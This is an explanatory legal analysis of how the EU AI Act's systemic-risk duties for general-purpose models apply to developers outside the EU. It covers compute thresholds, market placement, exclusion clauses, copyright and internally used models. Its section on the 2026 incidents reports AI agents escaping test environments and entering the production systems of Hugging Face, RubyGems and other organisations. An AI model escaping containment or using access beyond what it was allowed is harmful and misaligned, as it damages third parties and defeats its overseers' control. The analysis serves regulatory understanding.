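# How the EU's systemic-risk rules for AI models reach developers outside the EU

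## Which models the EU treats as posing systemic risk, and who develops them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, a European Union regulation adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI products on the EU market. Some of these rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 are examples. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The possible harms include cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, loss of human control over models, and large-scale manipulation or violation of people's basic rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

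The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on AI models through its AI Office. It does this alone, whereas national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service.

Most of the companies that develop these models are based outside the EU. When the Commission issued guidance on the rules in July 2025, CNA's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as developers that the rules would affect. Mistral is French and the other four are American. China has the other large group of developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission's first round of information requests, in August 2026, also went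 to Chinese companies. A Brussels office therefore supervises models that companies mostly train in the United States and China. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Both companies had admitted that their software made unplanned attacks on other firms during test runs.

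### The routes in Articles 51 and 52

Two articles of the Act determine which models carry the extra duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, left their structure and central number unchanged. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

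High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard changes as those models advance. Because this standard is hard to apply without testing every model against every other, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of two numbers). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the rules applied, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

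A provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks can start earlier, when the provider learns that the model will meet it. Developers reserve computing capacity well ahead and usually know the size of a training run before it ends, so a provider may have to notify the Commission while the model is still in training.

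When it submits the notice, the provider may argue that its model meets the condition but poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The provider bears the burden of proof, so if the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them and the model keeps its status. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines tie the argument to the model's capabilities. A company that used a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model would therefore have some basis for this argument, but one that merely thinks the threshold is out of date would not.

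The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. The first four, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy), and the kinds of input and output that the model handles. Further criteria cover performance in evaluations, autonomy, scalability, access to tools, and the number of users. Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion has to be met. Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a model with systemic risk that it becomes aware of and that nobody has notified.

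A provider that disagrees with a designation under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again. As worded, this provision covers only designated models, so it gives no such right to a provider whose model went over the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected.

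Classification is a model's status as posing systemic risk, and designation is one way a model can get that status, through a Commission decision about that particular model. A model above 10^25 operations is classified by law, without any act by the Commission. That classification rests on a presumption, so it involves no official judgement about what the model can do. Press reports confuse classification with designation. CNA, for example, described the July 2025 guidance as help for models that the Commission "has determined have systemic risks", but most models need no determination.

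Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the list. As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign of an official list or any designation decision. An online claim that the Commission named three models in May 2026 cites no document, and no official source confirms it.

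The AI Office seems to know which developers it regards as covered by the systemic-risk rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties in those requests. Developers file their notifications through a confidential system, so the Commission may well hold a full set. Outsiders can only infer which developers are likely covered from what developers publish about their training runs.

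### Estimating training compute

For the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, researchers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a small part of the network, and the other parameters add no operations for that token.

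OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these figures for their flagship models, so the American example here is a Meta model. Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The Chinese example is DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Both models are now old and are used here only to show the method.

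- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The first result matches the total that Meta reported and is almost four times the threshold. The second is about a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek's parameters by mistake would have given 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold, so the choice of parameter count can decide the legal result. With 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

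These estimates cover the main training run. Article 51 refers to the *cumulative* computation used for training, so later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback, add to the total. Those stages could push a model over the threshold if its main run ended just below it.

### Strong models below the threshold

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it ran, with less than a tenth of the compute. A developer's own comparison should be discounted somewhat, but the gap in compute is too large for that to change the conclusion. Sparse architectures, better data and training on the outputs of stronger models all let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. The Act allows for such gains. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and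 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons.

On a literal reading of Article 51, a model trained on 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold, already poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, because compute only creates a presumption. But the article specifies no benchmark or score, so the provider would have to run its own evaluations, conclude that its model matches the most advanced ones, and volunteer for extra duties. Few companies will do that, so in practice the European Commission has to designate the model. The Commission writes in its questions and answers that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. The Commission has also told companies that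 autonomy and tool use can be decisive in a designation.

The Commission needs evidence to designate a model, though, and this is easier to get when the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), because anyone can then count them and test the model. Even then, the size of the training set and the total compute stay secret unless the developer discloses them. For a closed model on a server in California or Hangzhou, the Commission depends on what the company hands over and any tests it can run from outside.

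Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had "de-prioritized" further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but providers have less guidance on when it would do so.

The threshold also catches more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission would not commit to one. The amended text of July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25. As a result, the presumption increasingly errs in both directions. Missing a strong model trained with little compute is the more worrying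 error, because a provider whose model is wrongly included at least has a chance to rebut the presumption.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects to the classification itself. The Act sorts AI *systems* into tiers of risk but general-purpose models into only two groups, which he argues abandons the proportionality expected of a risk-based law. He also argues that "systemic risk" serves mostly as a proxy for not knowing what these models will do. The first objection seems somewhat overstated, since the Act requires the detailed measures for providers to be proportionate to the risks, so they can still vary after classification. The second is harder to answer, because a count of operations at best predicts dangerous capability. Whether an EU finding measures capability at all becomes important once other states are asked to rely on it.

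### Duties, the Code of Practice and the dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, expressly including those that stem from the model's development. They must also track, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

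The systemic-risk rules also apply to openly released models. Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, normally exempts the provider from some documentation duties, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This matters for Chinese developers, several of which publish the weights of their best models. The Commission accepts that risks are harder to mitigate once the weights are public, and concludes that providers of such models may need to mitigate them before release.

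Article 55 states its requirements briefly, and the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety and security framework for its models generally, plus a report on each model, and files both with the AI Office. Carey's worry about delegation is relevant here because the provider does much of the work of deciding which risks its model poses and how much risk is acceptable.

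The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The full list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included no leading Chinese developer. None of the companies Arab 48 named in October 2026 is Chinese either, but the newspaper gave only examples.

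A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties, but it has to show compliance some other way. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say that the documents for submission include a report on how non-signatories intend to comply. Signing has some practical advantages, since the AI Office may take adherence into account in its monitoring and when it sets the amount of a fine.

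The duties arrived in stages:

- From 2 August 2025, providers of newly released models had to comply, and providers of models with systemic risk had to notify them.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce the rules, including with fines.
- By 2 August 2027, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply too.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties of model providers, and the power to fine them, already apply. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

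### Prescriptive and enforcement jurisdiction

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties extend to companies established outside the EU that place models on the Union market. International lawyers would describe this as a use of prescriptive jurisdiction, a state's power to make rules that apply to given people or conduct, including, within limits, conduct abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, and it normally ends at the state's own borders. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that, unless some rule permits it, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory. The Act can therefore bind a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou, but Commission officials have no right to enter its data centre there and copy the model's weights. To enforce the Act, they have to use what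 the company has, sells or wants inside the EU.

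## When a foreign developer places a model on the EU market

The Act can apply to a developer with no office, subsidiary or server in the EU. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or ..." (as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

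The Act covers a foreign developer of models only if it places a model on the EU market. The rule is wider for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. Article 2(1)(c), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if someone uses the system's output in the EU, but it does not mention models. Suppose a consultancy in Chicago writes a report with an American model that nobody offers in Europe, then emails the report to a client in Milan. The consultancy may come under the Act as the user of an AI system, but the company that trained the model does not.

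### Provider, placing on the market and making available

Three definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* decide when the link exists:

- A *provider* can be the body that developed the model or one that had it developed, as long as it places the model on the market under its own name or trademark.
- *Placing on the market* means first making the model available on the Union market.
- *Making available* means supplying the model, as part of a commercial activity, so that others can distribute or use it on the Union market. The supply may be paid or free.

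A developer that gives its model away can therefore still fall under the Act. The requirement of a commercial activity could exclude some academic work, however. When the Commission wrote its guidelines on these rules, it dropped several example models trained by universities and research non-profits because it considered them unrepresentative of the models that should be in scope. A company that publishes weights to win customers for its other services would find it hard to claim the same treatment.

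The word "first" means that a model is placed on the market only once, so it matters what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including fine-tuning and updates, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

For AI systems, but not for models, the Act defines importers and distributors as separate from the provider. If a foreign model reaches the EU through another company, the Commission therefore has to work out which of the two companies is the provider.

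### Four ways for a model to reach the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to examples of the usual ways to release a model. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls the examples useful but not sufficient, since each case still needs its own assessment.

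In the simplest case, a developer places a model on the EU market by giving customers there access to an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. This applies even if the weights stay in a data centre in Virginia. Offering the model through a cloud service or copying it onto a customer's own computers has the same effect.

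Publishing a model's weights on a public repository also counts as placing it on the EU market, if people in the EU can download them directly. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that hosts the repository. Public repositories are usually open worldwide, so a Chinese developer that has never signed a contract with a European customer can come under the Act by uploading the weights.

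Under Recital 97 of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market, the model counts as placed on the market too. This applies even if the developer doesn't release the model separately. The Commission's examples include chatbots on the web and apps in app stores. The developer then has the duties for models as well as those for systems. Where one company makes the model and another makes the product, the duties can fall on both, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*.

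The fourth case involves a chain of companies. Say a developer in California licenses its model to a software company in Tokyo, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Germany. The developer has dealt with nobody in the EU. Under the guidelines, its model is nevertheless on the EU market as soon as the app is, and the developer is normally the model's provider. The Commission's reason is that all general-purpose models in use in the EU should comply with the Act. The result for the developer is that another company's business decision can bring it under EU law, possibly before it knows about the decision. (If the software company had been in Berlin and had received the model there, the developer would have been the provider from that moment, before any app existed.)

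### The exclusion rule

The Californian developer can avoid this result. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the July 2025 text, it is the provider unless it has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use on the EU market, including building the model into systems meant for the EU. If it has done so, the company that builds the model into a system and brings that system to the EU becomes the model's provider instead. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says slightly more cautiously that the developer "may not" be the provider after a clear exclusion.

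The Commission does not specify what form the exclusion must take. It could presumably be a licence term or a contract with a reseller, perhaps backed by a technical block. A licence that only forbids people in the EU to run the weights would probably fall short, because it does not cover integrating them into systems. A website notice that the service is "not available in your region" seems even weaker. Models are included by default, so even a developer with no interest in Europe has to take steps to stay outside the Act. Some developers already write exclusions into their licences.

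The exclusion rule has a firmer legal basis for releasing the developer than for binding the company that brings the model into the EU. Article 3 defines making available as supply *for* distribution or use on the Union market, and the Commission's footnote to the rule refers to that definition. A developer that has forbidden all use in the EU has a good argument that it never supplied the model for that purpose.

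The company that brings the model into the EU is harder to fit within the Act's definition of a provider. A provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and this company did neither. Article 3 already calls such a company a "downstream provider", meaning the provider of an AI *system* that integrates a model. The Commission's best argument rests on the Act's purpose, because without the rule a model could be widely used in the EU with nobody responsible for it. The Court of Justice often gives weight to the purpose of EU legislation, but here it would have to read the definition of "provider" well beyond its wording.

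### A start-up that cannot test what it did not train

Suppose a ten-person company in Lyon builds a legal research tool on a model with public weights. The model's developer excludes the EU in its licence and has reported training compute of 5 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Under the exclusion rule, the company in Lyon becomes the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

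A company that places another developer's model on the EU market could meet some of the duties. It could use what the developer has published to notify the Commission, which asks for the training compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. It could pay testers to attack the model and write up what they find. But the technical documentation has to describe how the developer trained and tested the model, and the public summary has to describe the training data. The Commission also expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, which began with a pre-training run the company had no part in. If the company rents the model through an API outside the EU, it does not have the weights, and the developer can cut off its access for breaking the terms.

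The company would therefore be in breach from its first sale, and a well-advised founder would pick another model. In practice, the rule works as a ban on bringing excluded models into the EU. That may be what the Commission wants, but it gets no safety information this way, because the start-up doesn't have the evaluations it must hand over and the developer that has them is not required to share them.

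### A user who evades a geographic block

Suppose the developer blocks EU internet addresses and forbids use in the EU, but a student in Warsaw reaches its chatbot through a virtual private network, which makes her traffic appear to come from another country. It is hard to argue that the developer has supplied the model for use on the Union market. The student is not a provider either, since she has placed nothing on the market under her own name. She is also not a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system, because the definition in Article 3 excludes personal, non-professional use. The model is therefore in use in the EU and nobody has any duties for it, contrary to the Commission's stated aim.

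This is probably the right result for one student, but that is less clear for 200,000 paying subscribers whom the developer could identify from their bank cards. A developer that knowingly takes their money will struggle to show that its exclusion is unequivocal. The Commission might borrow a test from EU product law. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, an online offer counts as making a product available in the EU if the seller targets end users there. Prices in euros or a Polish version of the website would count against the developer, while closing EU accounts when it finds them would help its case.

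### A fine-tuner and the one-third rule

A company may also change a model before passing it on. In the guidelines, the Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, it uses compute:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

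Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a company would have to train all of the model's parameters on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach that limit. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which is a large job for most companies, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or roughly one five-thousandth of the limit. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

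Often the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original compute. The Commission then bases the limit on a fixed number instead. If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models, it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. A developer's secrecy can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers. If a developer trained a model on 3 × 10^26 operations and published the figure, its customers could use up to 10^26 to modify it. If the developer kept the figure secret and the customers could not estimate it, they would reach the limit with about a thirtieth of that.

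A fine-tuner that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new one and must notify the Commission. But its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover the modification. The exclusion rule does not narrow the Lyon start-up's duties in this way, even though the start-up did not modify the model. This difference is hard to justify, and the Commission could fix it by limiting the start-up's duties to what it can know and test.

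When a modification falls below the limit, the original developer remains the provider. The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit would change the systemic risk, which suggests that it expects developers to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Some of the most worrying modifications are small, such as training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes very little compute. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but a company that had relied on the figure could reasonably complain.

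The two rules together leave a gap. Suppose a German company lightly fine-tunes a model that the developer has excluded from the EU, then uploads the new weights to a public repository. The company has used too little compute to become a provider by modifying the model. The exclusion rule, as worded, applies to a company that builds the model into a *system*, and this company has only published weights. The Commission would probably say that the company was the first to make the model available in the EU. It was, but Article 3 also requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed.

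### Extraterritorial rule or condition of entry

Whether this is extraterritorial regulation depends on how one defines the term. Legal scholar Joanne Scott's *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014) defines a law as extraterritorial if it imposes obligations on people who have no relevant connection with the territory of the state that made it. The paper contrasts this with "territorial extension", where a connection with the territory triggers the law, but the regulator must consider conduct or circumstances abroad to decide whether someone has complied. For example, the EU admits imported meat only if the slaughterhouse abroad met standards equivalent to the EU's own.

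Article 2(1)(a) is territorial extension in this sense. A developer that opens its API to customers in Spain has chosen to enter the EU market, and the Act then applies to how it tested the model in California. The Tokyo case is less clear-cut, because the developer's only connections with the EU are another company's product and its own failure to exclude the EU. Without the exclusion rule, this would look much like imposing an obligation on a developer with no connection to the EU. The rule lets the developer avoid the obligation, possibly by adding only a few sentences to a contract.

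Ryngaert's *Whither Territoriality* (2014) is more sceptical of this kind of reasoning, arguing that the EU relies on territory only nominally when it sets conditions of market access for foreign goods and services. The objection has some force for AI models because one training run serves every market. A developer can easily switch off a chatbot feature for European users, but training a second model for them is expensive. If the EU sets a rule about training, the developer has to follow it for all its customers, leave the EU market, or pay for a separate model.

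Scott takes a fairly favourable view of the EU's practice. She describes it as "action-forcing contingent unilateralism", meaning that the EU acts alone to prompt other countries, or the world as a whole, to deal with shared problems, and pursues objectives that states have already agreed internationally. She therefore thinks it inaccurate to say that the EU is exporting its own norms. The AI Act's rules on models fit this description less well than the laws she had in mind, and here the EU does seem to be applying its own norms to whoever wants to enter its market. No treaty sets the 10^25 threshold or defines systemic risk, and the Act does not exempt providers whose home countries have equivalent rules.

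A developer that challenged the Act's reach before the Court of Justice could not expect much help from general principles of EU law. American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has made clear that it does, but in EU law "no presumption against extraterritorial extension operates", according to a passage by Scott in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU*. She cites *Zuchtvieh* (2015), in which the Court applied EU animal-welfare rules to the non-EU part of a cattle shipment's journey from Germany to Uzbekistan. The Court does not always extend EU law that far. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), it refused to hold that EU data-protection law always requires a search engine to remove links worldwide, noting that countries balance privacy and freedom of information differently. It left national authorities free to order worldwide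 removal.

### Copyright and training abroad

The copyright duty is the clearest example of a rule that governs training outside the EU. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs under the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rights holder has opted out, for example in a machine-readable notice on a website. According to Recital 106 of the Act, the duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for its training took place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. The law firm Freshfields describes the copyright additions to the Act as an apparent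 attempt to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training.

Suppose a developer copies a French newspaper's website onto servers in Nevada, even though the newspaper has opted out. American law may well allow the copying as fair use, and French copyright law does not govern what happens in Nevada. But if the developer then offers the model in France, recital 106 implies that it should have respected the opt-out when it collected the data. By then, removing the newspaper's influence from the trained model is very difficult. A developer that wants to be able to sell in the EU later therefore has to follow the EU rule during training.

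Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, sets out the objection that copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where copying happens decides whether it is lawful. He asks whether a developer that complied fully with the law of the country where it trained a model can still release that model in the EU. If the recital prevails, the developer may have to meet a standard that did not apply to the copying at the time. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) calls this problem an "extraterritorial gap". Meta and Google, which have an obvious interest in the subject, helped to fund Quintais's research. He states that he worked independently, and his argument does not depend on who funded it.

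The strongest version of the argument relies on the wording of Article 53, which requires a policy to comply with *Union* copyright law. If Union copyright law does not govern copying in Nevada, the policy need not cover that copying. Only the recital extends the duty to training abroad, and under the Court of Justice's case law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Quintais adds that the 27 member states have implemented the directive in different ways, so the level playing field that the recital is meant to protect does not fully exist within the EU either.

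The best reply is that recital 106 sets a condition for selling a product, as the rule on slaughterhouses does, and leaves copyright law unchanged. It does not make the copying in Nevada illegal or give the newspaper a right to sue over it, and the developer can avoid the condition by staying out of the EU market. The AI Office's task is also limited, since under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108* it should check whether the provider has met its copyright duties without assessing the training data work by work. This reply seems right on jurisdiction, because the EU may set conditions for market entry that concern conduct abroad. But the weakness in the text remains, and a provider that challenged a fine on that ground would have a serious case.

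The safety duties do not share this weakness, because Article 55 itself covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission therefore does not need a recital to reach work done abroad, and there is no established body of territorial law, like copyright, to contradict this reading. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that has placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market will struggle to argue that risks it created during training are outside the Act because the training took place at home.

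## Models that are tested or used only inside the company

A company that never offers a model to anyone outside has not, on an ordinary reading of the Act, placed it on the EU market. But its unreleased models may be its most capable. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Pistillo (2025) cites both figures in a legal commentary, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, and considers it an open question whether the Act applies when a company makes a model available only within its own organisation.

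If the AI Act does not cover internal use, a developer could use a dangerous model for months, perhaps to help build the next one, without telling the AI Office. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, but the AI Act has no such express requirement. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds several routes by which the Act might cover internal use, but describes their key boundaries as untested.

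### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, agents running on the models escaped the test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models had generated more than 700 agents that acted together, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders, an office in Paris and many European users.

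Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' production systems. The tests should have been cut off from the internet but were not.

In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages used by programmers around the world. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI had not done so.

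It is unclear how many of the affected systems were in the EU. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that agents from several developers attacked European, Australian and American websites as well as Hugging Face. But in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents had happened in Europe.

All of these incidents happened during tests, when the models were not doing work for the company. The Act treats testing and internal use differently, so an argument that covers a coding assistant used by a developer's engineers may not cover a model under evaluation.

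### What the Act exempts

Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Because this definition excludes the model itself and not just the activity, a developer could argue that its unreleased research model is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so none of the duties for such models apply to it.

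Another exemption, in Article 2(6), has no time limit but is narrower. It covers models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo's examples include models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study how to detect it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and Pistillo both classify work on a company's next commercial model as product-oriented research, so a model that helps with that work would not qualify.

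Publishing code or models can end the protection for research, even if nobody sells them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who put code and models online with their papers may be liable under the Act, despite its stated commitment not to interfere with science.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes. This exception probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, even though the model ended up inside Hugging Face's servers. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, that the provider runs outside a laboratory to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients would be an example. OpenAI had planned an isolated test and lost control of it.

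### Duties from the start of pre-training

Andrš argued in September 2026 that models may fall under the Act even if they are never released to the public. Officials and lawyers have made three claims, any of which could support this conclusion: the duties apply throughout a model's life, internal use can count as placing a model on the market, and the Act applies if a loss of control affects the EU market.

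When Soares asked about the incidents, the Commission said that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the Commission's position in the same way. The Act gives that position some support. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a provider may have to notify the Commission while it is still training the model. The Code of Practice goes further, because its signatories promise to proceed with development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable.

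However, these duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider of a model by placing it on the market. The rule about the whole life of a model determines how far back the duties go once the Act covers that model, not which models the Act covers. Pistillo warns against confusing the two. Similarly, the EU's rules for imported meat govern how a Brazilian slaughterhouse treats cattle whose meat will go to Europe, but not cattle whose meat will go to São Paulo.

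The comparison isn't perfect, because a slaughterhouse usually knows where its meat will go, while a developer may not decide whether to release a model until training is over. A developer that intends to sell in the EU would be wise to comply from the start, because after the release it will have to account for the whole period. If it shelves the model, it has a good argument that it never had any duties for it. After a serious accident in testing, a company therefore has an incentive to abandon the model or release it only outside the EU, since it might then avoid the Commission's questions.

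The Commission has a better argument if the unreleased model is closely related to a released one. Suppose OpenAI made its research model by further training a model that it already sold in the EU. The guidelines treat later training as part of the same model's life, so both would be versions of one model that OpenAI had already placed on the market. Tests of the research version would then not come "prior to" the model's placement on the market, so Article 2(8) would not exempt them, even if OpenAI described the research version as internal-only.

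If Anthropic ran any of the three tests on a model that customers in the EU could already use, the exemption for testing before release no longer applied.

A developer could reply that this reading leaves little of the exemption. Companies often build on one pre-trained model for a year or more, and on the Commission's view the first release would end the exemption for all later experiments on it. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which might treat a heavily retrained model as a new one. This reading still seems to be the Commission's most promising route, because it relies on a market placement that really happened. It fails if the developer trained the research model from scratch and has never released any version of it.

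### Internal use under recital 97

The Act also has a broader idea of use than its market language suggests, and Pistillo builds an argument for covering internal models from it:

- Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including "for own use in the Union".
- Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider puts a system built on it into service, as well as when the provider offers the system to others.
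- A model needs other software before it can do much useful work, so companies almost always build their internal models into systems.

It would follow that a company places a model on the EU market when it gives its own staff in the EU a tool built on that model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, is an example of this kind of tool. Google has said that AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve is built on.

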